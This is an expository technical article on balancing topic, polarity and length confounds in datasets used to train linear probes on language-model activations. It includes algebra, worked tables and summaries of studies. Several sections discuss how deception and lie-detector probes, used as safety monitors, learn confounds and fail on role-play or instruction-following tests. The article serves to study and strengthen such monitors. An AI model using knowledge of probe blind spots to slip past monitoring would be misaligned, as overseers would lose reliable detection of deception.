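# Balancing topic, polarity and length in datasets for training probes

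## What probes learn from unbalanced data

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal state as input and predicts a property of the text or of the model's behaviour, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Researchers use probes to study what information a model represents and to monitor models for deception. A probe learns from labelled examples, in which the property of interest seldom varies on its own. If most false statements in a training set are also negated, long or about one topic, a probe can score well by detecting negation, length or topic instead of falsehood. A nuisance variable is a known property of the text that the probe should not use. It becomes a confound when it predicts the label in the training data, alone or in combination with other nuisance variables. Balancing a dataset means sampling, matching or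 weighting its examples so that the nuisance variables no longer predict the label.

### Fitting a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, called the activation. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* distinguishes the original model *f*, the original dataset that trained it, the probing classifier *g*, and the probing dataset that trains *g*. Training *g* leaves *f* unchanged. The researcher must also choose where to read the activation. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read it over the punctuation mark that ends a statement, because their experiments had found information about the whole statement there.

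The simplest probe is the difference in means. Its direction is μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the mean activation of the false ones. The score of a new statement is the dot product of its activation *h* with that direction.

Logistic regression instead fits a weight vector *w* and an intercept *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), gives the probability that the statement is true. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) gives a version in which the loss is the average of −log σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) over the positive examples plus the average of −log(1 − σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)) over the negative ones. At *w* = 0 and *b* = 0, the gradient with respect to *w* is −½(μ⁺ − μ⁻). Gradient descent from zero therefore first moves *w* along the difference in means, and later steps give more influence to the examples that the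 probe still gets wrong.

Neither procedure contains any information about truth except the labels, so any direction along which the two classes differ will do. A toy model shows how much of a confound gets in. Let *T* be 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, let *N* be 1 for affirmative statements and 0 for negated ones, and suppose that activations have the form *h* = *T*u + *N*v + noise, with u the direction for truth and v the direction for polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). Then

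μ⁺ − μ⁻ = u + [P(*N* = 1 | *T* = 1) − P(*N* = 1 | *T* = 0)] v.

If 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones are affirmative, the probe direction is u + 0.6v, where u is the shift in activations from false to true and v is the shift from negated to affirmative. If u and v are perpendicular and equally long, changing a statement's polarity moves the score 60% as far as changing it from false to true. Klein (2026) simulated activations of this form in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. When the label and the nuisance feature agreed in 90% of training examples, the ratio was about 0.75 for both logistic and difference-in-means probes, compared with the predicted 0.8.

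A probe can use a confound even when truth alone is enough for perfect accuracy, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume that the activation splits cleanly into features caused by the concept and other features, and that the concept's own features classify every training example correctly. On such separable data, logistic regression trained for long enough tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the other features also separate the labels among just those nearest examples, giving those features a small weight moves the examples farther from the boundary, so the best solution has a non-zero weight on the confound. A correlation confined to a few hard examples can therefore be enough to make the probe use the confound. Separable data are common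 when activations have more dimensions than the dataset has examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, for example, found perfect separation in training for all 148 concepts they tried.

Test accuracy on similar data does not reveal the problem. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. Klein compares the score *T* with the score *T* + α*N*, where α is between 0 and 1. Both reach an AUROC of 1, because even under the second score every true statement scores at least 1 and every false one at most α. However, only the second score changes when a statement's polarity changes and its truth does not.

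### A running example

Suppose a researcher collects 800 statements about geography and history, half of them true. Some come from a textbook and others from paid writers, who often made a false statement by inserting "not" into a true one, as in "The city of Paris is not in France." Most negated statements are therefore false, and they tend to be a token longer and to come from the writers. Polarity, length and source are all confounded with truth because of how the writers made false statements.

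A stratum is the set of statements that share one combination of nuisance values, such as negated history statements, and a cell is the part of a stratum with one label. The table leaves out length and source and shows four ways the 800 statements might be distributed. Each entry gives true statements first, then false ones.

| | Unbalanced | Marginal balance only | Joint balance | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
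| Affirmative, geography | 160 / 40 | 160 / 40 | 150 / 150 | 100 / 100 |
| Negated, geography | 40 / 160 | 40 / 160 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| Affirmative, history | 160 / 40 | 40 / 160 | 150 / 150 | 100 / 100 |
| Negated, history | 40 / 160 | 160 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| Best guess from polarity alone | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best guess from polarity and topic | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Marginal balance means that the label is independent of each nuisance variable separately. The second column meets that condition, but topic and polarity together still predict the label, so their combination is an interaction confound. Joint balance means that the label is independent of the combination of all the nuisance variables, so the share of true statements is the same in every stratum. That share need not be half, and the strata can differ in size. A crossed dataset has the same number of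 examples in every cell. This is a stronger condition because it also makes topic and polarity independent of each other, but it requires many examples. Adding three length bands and two sources to the example gives 24 strata and 48 cells, so 800 statements provide fewer than 17 per cell.

All four columns contain 400 true and 400 false statements. An equal split of labels sets chance accuracy at 50% and affects the intercept, but it does not stop polarity from predicting the label. In the first column, the rule "affirmative means true" is still right for 80% of the statements. Reweighting the two classes does not help either, because the loss above already averages over each class separately, and the difference in means depends on what each class contains, not on its size.

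Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on ResNet50, an image network, for 148 object concepts, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each probe. They then collected images without the object that the probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those as the positive class. The second probe had never seen the object under a positive label, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the first. Some of the wrongly flagged images may contain things that closely resemble the object, so the 74% may not come entirely from background and context. Even so, the even split clearly did not confine the first probe to its concept.

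Klein's experiments on language models vary the correlation between a target and a nuisance while keeping the labels balanced. The four main settings include a reviewer's opinion of the service (target) paired with their opinion of the food (nuisance), and surgeon versus nurse paired with gender. Label and nuisance agree in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training examples. Klein then edits test texts so that only the nuisance changes, and divides the average shift in score by the gap between the two target classes. A value of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means a shift as large as a change of class. At 90% agreement on Qwen2.5-7B, probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best shifted by 0.54 to 0.83 when only the opinion of the food changed, and by 0.09 to 0.42 when only gender did. At 50% agreement, the net shift stayed within 0.08 of zero in three of the four settings. Probes can learn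 a nuisance even if it has no natural tie to the target. First-person writing is about equally common in positive and negative product reviews, yet probes picked it up once the training sample linked it to sentiment.

Milder correlations did less harm. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that logistic probes for sentiment, subject domain, voice and tense held steady until two concepts correlated at about 0.5 in training, and got worse beyond that. Klein's results fit this fairly well. His 70% and 90% agreement correspond to correlations of 0.4 and 0.8, and at 70% the best probes shifted by at most 0.14 in three settings, though by up to 0.54 on the restaurant reviews. Mueller and colleagues used sentences from an artificial grammar, where concepts are unusually easy to tell apart, so 0.5 is not a safe limit for natural text. They also note that two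 concepts that always occur together can't be separated without further assumptions, but that a few examples in which they differ make separation possible in principle. The 80 true negated statements in the running example are such examples.

### What balancing leaves in the model

Balancing the probing dataset changes the fitted direction but not the model's activations. The frozen model computes the same activation for "The city of Paris is not in France" whichever dataset contains the sentence, so probes can still read polarity, topic and length from the activations. In the toy model, once polarity is independent of truth, the bracketed term in the formula is zero and the difference in means is u.

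That makes the score insensitive to polarity only if u and v are perpendicular. Otherwise, if both have length 1, the score is *T* + *cN* plus noise, where *c* is the cosine of the angle between them, and even a probe trained on perfectly balanced data reacts to polarity. Klein found such an overlap in the restaurant reviews, where the directions for service and food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. After training at 50% agreement, the net shift from food edits on Qwen2.5-7B was still between 0.02 and 0.28 for the best probes. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel when averaged, so the median net shift was 0.07 while the median absolute shift was 0.25.

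Logistic regression can tilt its direction away from v so that variation in polarity interferes less with the classification. Marks and Tegmark consider this tilt a weakness because the probe no longer points along the model's direction for truth, which they prefer to locate with the difference in means. The tilt is an advantage for a monitor that should ignore polarity. On the restaurant reviews, Klein's logistic probes showed much less of the overlap than the geometry alone would suggest.

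### Earlier controls in probing research

Probing researchers began controlling for nuisance variables in work on sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole sentences. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences of 5 to 28 words, and aimed for equal class sizes. Several tasks also had their own controls. Longer sentences tend to have deeper parse trees, so for the tree-depth task the team sampled sentences so that depth and length were not correlated. In the task on the main verb's tense, no target verb form appeared in both training and test data. In the task of detecting a substituted word, the new word formed pairs with its neighbors that were about as frequent as the original pairs. In the task of detecting whether two clauses had been reversed, the clauses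 were balanced in length.

Simple baselines show how well these controls worked. A classifier that saw only sentence length scored 18.1% on tree depth, against 17.9% for always guessing the most common class, so the sampling had worked. With eight equal classes, that guess would have scored 12.5%, so the classes were evidently not quite equal in size. On tense, length alone scored 56.5% where chance was 50%, and a classifier based on word frequencies reached 77.7%. Conneau and colleagues did not regard the 77.7% as a sign of a confound. Verbs in a sentence usually share a tense, and they considered the cues from other verbs part of the natural redundancy of language. That is reasonable if the question is whether an embedding carries information about tense, but less so if the claim is that the embedding identifies the main verb.

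*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that a model's representations can retain a feature even when it is uninformative for the model's task. The researchers controlled the data used to train the model, rather than the data used to train the probe. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model with the task. They trained sentence encoders on these pairs, then probed them for tense using ordinary mixed data. One encoder gave 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors; with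 random starting vectors, both figures fell to about 63%. But in an artificial task, where the researchers inserted a letter into half of the strings at random, a probe could still detect the letter well above chance.

When Belinkov's survey appeared, the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition had received little study. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception that differ mainly in their training data. On a test where the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true answer breaks it, seven of the eight ranked most false answers above true ones on Llama 3.3 70B. One of them, trained on affirmative and negated statements, had an AUROC of 0.105. The team then trained a new probe on similar statements, adding one more topic and questions that the system prompt tells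 the model to answer wrongly, so that following instructions no longer correlated with truth. The new probe scored 1.000 on the formatting test, which closely resembles its training data. In a harder test, both true and false answers came after an instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther. The new probe's AUROC on this test was 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the older probe. On Gemma 4 31B, however, another of the older probes scored almost perfectly on all three of the team's confound tests but only 0.171 on the role-playing test, probably because of confounds that nobody had yet listed.

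## Why balancing each variable separately is not enough

The running example included a dataset with marginal balance only, in which topic and polarity together still predicted the label. Such a dataset can arise by accident. Suppose 400 statements come from two sources. The history statements come from writers who made most of their false statements by inserting "not" into true ones. The science statements come from a list of popular misconceptions and their corrections, so the affirmative ones are mostly false ("Humans use only a tenth of their brains") and the negated ones are mostly true. These two patterns cancel out in the totals. Each table entry lists true statements first, then false ones.

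| | Affirmative | Negated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 100 / 100 |
| Science | 20 / 80 | 80 / 20 | 100 / 100 |
| Total | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 200 / 200 |

Guessing whether a statement is true from its topic alone or its polarity alone gives 50% accuracy. But guessing "true" for affirmative history statements and negated science statements, and "false" for the rest, gives 80% accuracy (320 of the 400 statements).

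### When a linear probe can use the combination

Let *s* be +1 for history and −1 for science, and let *z* be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The 80% rule depends on the product *sz*. A linear probe adds weighted features but does not multiply them, so it can use the rule only if the activations already encode *sz* along some direction.

Suppose the activations contain only two directions, one for topic and one for polarity. Each class is half history and half affirmative, so the true and false statements have the same average activation. *Concept erasure*, the removal of a property from activations, relies on a theorem that covers this case. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if the class averages are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as logistic loss. This is because replacing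 every activation with its class average can't raise a linear predictor's expected loss, and if the averages are equal, every example then gets the same prediction.

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem does not cover it. The rule "true only if history and affirmative" needs only a threshold on *s* + *z*, and it is right for 260 of the 400 statements (65%). Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its expected loss is lowest when both weights are zero. This difference between accuracy and loss matters when testing whether a model encodes an exclusive or (XOR), a feature that depends only on whether two other features agree. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* points out that a plain "or" already predicts an XOR with about 75% accuracy, so a probe that scores 70% is no evidence that the model encodes one.

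If the activations have a direction for *sz*, the average value along it is +0.6 for the true statements and −0.6 for the false ones, and a probe can reach the full 80%. Such a direction exists unless inserting "not" shifts the average activation by the same vector in history as in science. A nonlinear network is unlikely to meet this condition exactly, and some experiments have found XOR directions even for unrelated features.

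With *k* binary nuisance variables, there are 2^*k* − 1 products of one or more variables, and balancing each variable separately balances only *k* of them. For ten variables, that is 10 out of 1,023. Balancing every pair of variables still leaves out products of three or more, and every phrase in natural text is a combination. Joint balancing balances all the products.

### How a nuisance variable changes the truth direction

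Joint balance still leaves another kind of interaction, in which polarity changes how the model represents truth. Let *y* be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and write the activation as

*h* = m + *y*t + *z*p + *yz*i + noise,

where m is a constant vector, t is the direction for truth, p is the direction for polarity and i is the direction for their interaction. The noise averages zero in every cell. Compared with the earlier toy model, u is now 2t, v is 2p and the interaction is new. The class averages are

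μ⁺ = m + t + E[*z* | *y* = 1] (p + i)

μ⁻ = m − t + E[*z* | *y* = −1] (p − i),

where E[*z* | *y* = 1] is the average of *z* among the true statements. Subtracting gives

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2t + (E[*z* | *y* = 1] − E[*z* | *y* = −1]) p + (E[*z* | *y* = 1] + E[*z* | *y* = −1]) i.

The weight on p is the difference between the two averages, and the weight on i is their sum. The table shows the formula's results for four datasets. Its last two columns give the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, as a multiple of the gap after training on crossed data. These values hold if t, p and i are perpendicular and i is half as long as t.

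| Training data | Average *z*, true / false | Difference in means | Gap on affirmative | Gap on negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of true and 20% of false are affirmative | 0.6 / −0.6 | 2t + 1.2p | 1 | 1 |
| All affirmative | 1 / 1 | 2t + 2i | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% of each class is affirmative | 0.8 / 0.8 | 2t + 1.6i | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Crossed | 0 / 0 | 2t | 1 | 1 |

Making polarity independent of the label removes p from the probe but not i. Both disappear only if *z* averages zero within each class, meaning that half of each class is affirmative. Four cells of equal size meet this condition, but the two classes can also differ in size. In the confounded dataset of the top row, the interaction happens to cancel, but polarity itself changes the score.

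An all-affirmative dataset passes any test for correlation with polarity, because polarity is constant and can't correlate with anything. On new affirmative statements, the i component helps by widening the gap between true and false. On negated statements, the gap is proportional to |t|² − |i|², so the probe can't separate true from false if i is as long as t, and it ranks false statements above true ones if i is longer. The same applies to every other property that the training data hold constant, such as topic or writer.

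Including a few negated examples helps only a little. If i is as long as t and 10% of each class is negated, the gap is 1.8 on affirmative statements and 0.2 on negated ones. The researcher could instead compute the difference in means separately for affirmative and negated statements, then average the two results with equal weight. The two differences are 2t + 2i and 2t − 2i, so their average is 2t regardless of the size of each group, although a small group makes it noisier.

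### How logistic regression differs

Logistic regression also takes account of how much the activations vary within each class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe a family of directions proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻),

where Σ is the average covariance matrix within the two classes and I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, the direction is the difference in means. As λ shrinks, the formula gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot. At λ = 0 it gives Fisher's linear discriminant, provided Σ has an inverse. Logistic regression has this same direction if both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance and the data are unlimited.

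The adjustment makes a large difference for the dataset in which 90% of each class is affirmative. If t and i have length 1 and the noise has variance 0.25 in every direction, the negated examples add a variance of 0.36 along i within each class. Fisher's discriminant then reduces the weight on i, relative to t, from 0.8 to 0.33 by multiplying it by 0.25/(0.25 + 0.36). The gap on negated statements becomes half the gap on affirmative ones instead of a ninth. (Logistic regression would give a somewhat different weight, because the true and false statements in this model vary in different directions.) But if every training statement is affirmative, only noise varies along i within each class, and t and i occur only as the sum t + i, so no fitting procedure can tell them apart.

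Difference in means and logistic regression often find similar directions in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two directions at each layer of a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. Honest and dishonest examples overlapped more in Qwen, and such overlap can move the logistic regression direction away from the difference in means. In three other models, Sadeghi and Becker found that for both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best changed the model's behavior lay closer to the difference in means than the one that best separated the classes.

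When a dataset has fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, a lightly regularized logistic probe tends towards the maximum-margin boundary described earlier. Without noise, this boundary would depend only on which cells contain examples, not on how many they contain, so a dataset with 90% affirmative statements would give the direction t, as a crossed dataset does. But with noise in thousands of dimensions, the probe can separate the few examples in a small cell by the noise particular to each one, and use the confound to classify the rest.

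Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, simulated this with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions. The label and a nuisance feature agreed in 90% of the examples, and the nuisance feature had five times the scale of the feature that defined the label. An ordinary logistic probe relied heavily on the nuisance feature. The maximum-margin solution minimizes the sum of *v*ₖ²/λₖ over the data's principal directions, where λₖ is the variance along direction *k* and *v*ₖ is the weight on that direction after rescaling to unit variance. A given weight *v*ₖ therefore adds less to the sum when the direction has high variance.

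Whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations, removes this preference. For the simulation's settings, the paper's limiting formula implies that a change in the nuisance feature changes a whitened probe's score only about 2% as much as a change in the label does, even though the 90% agreement is still in the training data. On real data, the benefit depended on the confound. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which background correlates with species, whitening raised accuracy in the worst cell by 13.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words correlate with contradiction, it made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and that the task may need it. Whitening is therefore a weak substitute for balancing when the nuisance variable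 is polarity.

### Matching averages and matching distributions

Balancing can also fail within a single variable, such as length. Suppose all 200 true statements have 10 tokens, while 100 false statements have 5 and the other 100 have 15. Both classes average 10 tokens, so length has zero correlation with the label, but the distance from 10 tokens still separates the classes perfectly.

A probe can exploit this if the activations encode some curved function of length. If they contain a direction for the square of the length, the true statements average 100 along it and the false ones 125. In general, for any function *f* of the nuisance variables that the model encodes along a direction d, the difference in means contains the term

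(E[*f* | true] − E[*f* | false]) d.

Matching average lengths removes this term only for functions that are linear in length. Matching the whole distribution of lengths removes it for every function of length, and matching the joint distribution of length, topic and polarity removes it for every function of all three.

Some models encode quantities along curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model stores a quantity along a straight line. Ten features covered the range, each active over a band of counts such as 35 to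 55 or 45 to 65. One linear direction can therefore indicate that a count is close to a particular value, which is what a probe would need in the example with 5, 10 and 15 tokens.

Statement length is a different quantity, so a model might encode it differently. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models, using bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and numeric size. They found them where the model could compute the quantity locally from token identity. Tasks that required information from several positions, or understanding meaning, gave higher-dimensional or incoherent patterns. A researcher can't know in advance which functions of length a model makes available, which is a good reason to match distributions.

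The usual way to match a distribution is to divide the variable into bins and balance the label within each. But true and false statements can still differ within a bin. For example, a bin of 10 to 14 tokens might contain equal numbers of both, with the true statements averaging 11 tokens and the false ones 13. If every bin has the same proportion of true statements, the overall difference in average length is a weighted average of the differences within bins, so it can't exceed 4 tokens when each bin spans five consecutive lengths. Narrower bins lower this limit but contain fewer examples each.

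Two groups can also have the same average over a whole dataset but different averages within each class. This matters for researchers who edit the activations instead of balancing the data. The LEACE method changes activations just enough to give two groups, such as affirmative and negated statements, the same average. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if label and group are correlated, an edit can't make the group averages equal both overall and within each class without also destroying the linear signal for the label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, and 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones are affirmative. If polarity had no effect on a probe's average score within either class, affirmative statements would still score higher overall, by 60% of the gap between true and false, because more of them are true. To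 make the overall averages equal, the edit has to introduce a polarity effect of the same size in the opposite direction within each class.

He and colleagues confirmed this on four image encoders and 85 pairs of facial attributes. After the edit, attribute information remained within the classes for all four encoders, and audits that ignored the classes were more misleading when the attributes were more strongly correlated. Nonlinear classifiers can recover still more, because equal averages are a much weaker condition than independence. Balancing the data so that polarity and truth are independent removes the conflict, which this kind of editing can't do.

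### Which of two correlated features a probe learns

The datasets so far contain at least some examples where the nuisance variable and the label disagree. When the two always agree, the labels can't determine which one the probe learns, so the result depends on the activations. Let a and b be the shifts in average activation caused by the labeled feature and the nuisance variable. A difference-in-means probe trained on such data points along a + b. On a text where the two disagree, its score relative to the midpoint is proportional to (a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|², whatever the angle between a and b, so the probe's classification matches whichever one causes the larger shift.

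A set of experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, tested this with 37 features of short passages, including language, lying, harmfulness, hedging and capital letters. In one case, the training data was Spanish code and English prose, and the test data was Spanish prose and English code. The experimenters could build such datasets for 663 pairs of features, and they trained probes on both possible pairings in each, for a total of 1,326 cases. A language model wrote most of the passages, and both classes used the same topics. The probes read activations averaged over the whole passage.

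A single number per feature, which the experimenters call its *feature strength*, predicted most of the results. They fitted the strengths so that the difference between two features' strengths matched the probe's preference between them, measured as a log-odds ratio on the test texts. When they predicted a held-out pair from the others, they correctly identified the feature the probe preferred 96.5% of the time and explained 85% of the variance in the margins. The size of a feature's shift in average activation predicted its strength well, as the algebra suggests. The ranking of features by strength was nearly the same in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

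Language and "leetspeak" (such as writing *3* for *e*) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Safety monitors look for these weaker features, so if the training data contains a confound, a probe is likely to learn the confound instead. Making the weaker feature more blatant hardly helped. For example, when every sentence of a passage was an outrageous lie, the probe might still classify the passage by whether it was emotional. Across the pairs tested, greater intensity moved the probe's log-odds by 0.22 on average, compared with margins of 5 to 20 when one feature clearly dominated. It changed which feature dominated in only one of 663 results. Adding an instruction that named the intended feature also did little to help the probes.

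The experimenters got better results by adding counterexamples, which were texts in which the features disagreed, labeled according to the weaker feature. The number of these texts mattered, not their share of the dataset. This result doesn't match the formula for the difference in means, which contains only proportions. It fits logistic regression better, because examples that the probe still gets wrong have more influence on the fit.

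They also tried filling only three of the four cells. For example, a classifier meant to learn lying rather than emotional tone might be trained on emotional lies, unemotional lies and unemotional truths, but no emotional truths. Classifiers trained this way classified the missing cell correctly in 69% of the pairs, and most of the failures were among safety-related behaviors such as lying. In the notation used above, with lying as *y* and emotional tone as *z*, the difference in means from three equally filled cells, weighted equally within each class, is 2t + p − i, so it still contains the confound. A maximum-margin probe on the same three noise-free averages would point along t if i were zero, because the averages would then be three corners of a parallelogram and would determine the fourth. If i is not zero, they give no information about the position of the fourth.

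The finding about probes is fairly believable because simple algebra predicts it and the ranking recurs across models. The details are less certain. AI agents did much of the work, and the experimenters thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, though they gave the overall story around an 80% chance of being right.

### Measuring the interaction in a real model

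The formula for the difference in means is exact for real activations as well as for the toy model, because the four vectors m, t, p and i can be chosen to match any average activations in the four cells defined by truth and polarity. If A and B are the average activations for true and false affirmative statements, and C and D are the averages for true and false negated statements, then i = (A − B − C + D)/4. A researcher with examples in all four cells can therefore measure i and calculate how a given imbalance would change a difference-in-means probe.

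Noise alone gives the estimate of i a nonzero length. With 5,120 dimensions, a noise standard deviation of 1 in each, and 100 examples per cell, the estimate is about 3.6 long even if the true i is zero. We can avoid this problem by splitting the data in half, estimating i in each half, and taking the dot product of the two estimates, which has an expected value of |i|².

The lengths of t, p and i depend on the model, the layer and the token position, so they can't be derived by algebra alone. Algebra also can't show that t represents truth. In a crossed dataset, 2t is the difference between true and false statements, averaged over the two polarities, and it includes the effect of any unlisted variable that differs between them. If the writers of the false statements also used more capital letters, t includes the effect of capitalization, even when topic, polarity and length are perfectly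 balanced.

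## Causal conditions under which balancing works, fails or does harm

Two datasets can have the same correlation between label and nuisance variable and still respond differently to balancing, because the correlation has different causes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples from online reviews. The star rating a reviewer gives a film influences what they write, so predicting the rating from the text is an anti-causal task, in which the classifier infers a cause from its effect. Predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful is a causal task, because they vote in response to the text.

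A causal graph records such differences. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from *A* to *B* means *A* directly influences *B*. Two variables with no arrow between them can still be correlated if something else influences both, or if selection into the dataset favors certain combinations of their values. The graph implies which variables are independent, and which become independent once we hold others constant.

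### When balancing is enough

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, use causal graphs to work out when joint balancing succeeds. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the label, *Z* the nuisance variable and *P* the distribution of the original data. The jointly balanced distribution is

*Q*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *P*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) · *P*(*Y*)*P*(*Z*) / *P*(*Y*, *Z*).

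The fraction is an example's weight, which is the share that its combination of label and nuisance value would have if the two were independent, divided by that combination's actual share. In the unbalanced version of the running example, true affirmative statements make up 40% of the data but would make up 25% under independence, so each gets a weight of 0.625. False affirmative statements make up 10% but would also make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 2.5. The weights leave the overall shares of true and of affirmative statements unchanged. They are defined only if every combination of label and nuisance value occurs in the data, which is the overlap condition.

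Balancing only the classes can make *Z* less balanced. Suppose that a quarter of the statements are true, and that all the true ones and a third of the false ones are affirmative. Half of all statements are then affirmative, but giving the two classes equal weight raises that share to two-thirds.

Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into three parts, here called *L*, *B* and *M*. *L* is causally connected only to the label, *B* only to the nuisance, and *M* to both. In photographs of animals, *L* might be the animal's shape, *B* the background, and *M* the color of the fur, which depends on both species and habitat. The classifier receives only the whole input and has to separate the parts itself.

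The goal is a classifier whose expected loss stays the same however *Z* relates to *Y*, provided that *P*(*Y*) and *P*(*X* | *Y*, *Z*) do not change. Schrouff and colleagues call such a classifier risk-invariant. They prove that the classifier with the lowest expected loss on *Q* is risk-invariant, and also the best possible across all these distributions, if two conditions hold in the balanced data (Proposition 4.2):

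- *L* ⊥ *Z* | *Y*. Among examples with the same label, *L* has the same distribution at every value of the nuisance variable.
- E[*Y* | *X*] = E[*Y* | *L*]. Once *L* is known, the rest of the input does not help to predict the label.

Corollary 4.3 gives conditions on the original data that guarantee both: *L* ⊥ *Z* | *Y* and {*B*, *M*} ⊥ {*Y*, *L*} | *Z*. The latter means that once we know the nuisance value, *B* and *M* carry no information about the label or about *L*. A short calculation shows why this works. Write *r* for the values of *B* and *M* together. Under these conditions,

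*Q*(*y* | *l*, *r*) ∝ *P*(*y*) *P*(*l* | *y*) Σ_z *P*(*z*) *P*(*r* | *z*).

The sum is the same for both labels, so it cancels, and only *l* affects the prediction. In the unbalanced data, *P*(*z* | *y*) would replace *P*(*z*), so the sum would differ between labels and the best classifier would use *r*.

This extends a result in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) for a single graph in which label and nuisance both influence the input. The proof assumes that *L* can be recovered exactly from the input, and it applies to the whole distribution. In a finite sample, the weights make the fitted classifier more variable, so Makar and colleagues add a penalty for differences in its internal representation between nuisance values. They also show that, without reweighting, the penalty biases the estimates if label and nuisance are correlated.

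Even when the data meet the conditions, balancing works only if the fitted classifier comes close to the best one. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a simple classifier on top of a representation can do so only if it can discard what the representation contains about *B* and *M*. Balancing cannot ensure this. They suspect this is why retraining just the last layer of a network on balanced data has worked only for networks pretrained on large datasets. A linear probe on frozen activations is also a simple classifier on a fixed representation, so it may fail even when the text satisfies Corollary 4.3.

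### Results for four graphs

Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing on images of handwritten digits and on product reviews. In the digit tasks, a network had to decide whether a digit was below five. Noise in a color tied to the nuisance variable covered the top of each image. In the review task, a language model predicted whether readers had found a review helpful. Here the nuisance variable determined whether common words such as "the" ended in "xxxx" or "yyyy". The last two columns of the table come from test data in which the label had no link to the nuisance variables.

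| Causal structure | Training data | Accuracy, training distribution | Accuracy, no link | Worst-group accuracy, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label influences input (digits) | Unbalanced | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Label influences input (digits) | Jointly balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Input influences label (reviews) | Classes balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Input influences label (reviews) | Jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |
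| Another nuisance left unbalanced (digits) | Jointly balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Feature mixes label and nuisance (digits) | Jointly balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

When the label influenced the input, balancing worked as the theory predicts. In the unbalanced data, 95% of the low digits but only 10% of the high ones had red noise. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.380 to 0.836. It also reduced the accuracy with which a linear classifier could read the noise color from the model's last hidden layer, from 99.6% to chance level (48.6%). Balancing a probe's training data can't remove the color information in this way if the model is frozen.

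On the reviews, accuracy on the training distribution was 0.658 with only the classes balanced and 0.574 with joint balance. Schrouff and colleagues describe this as a large drop in performance. However, the two figures come from different distributions, and word endings still help to predict the label when only the classes are balanced. On data without that link, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate, at 0.583 against 0.558. The drop to 0.574 is therefore weak evidence that balancing destroyed useful information. A later experiment on the same reviews, which used a penalty, gives better evidence.

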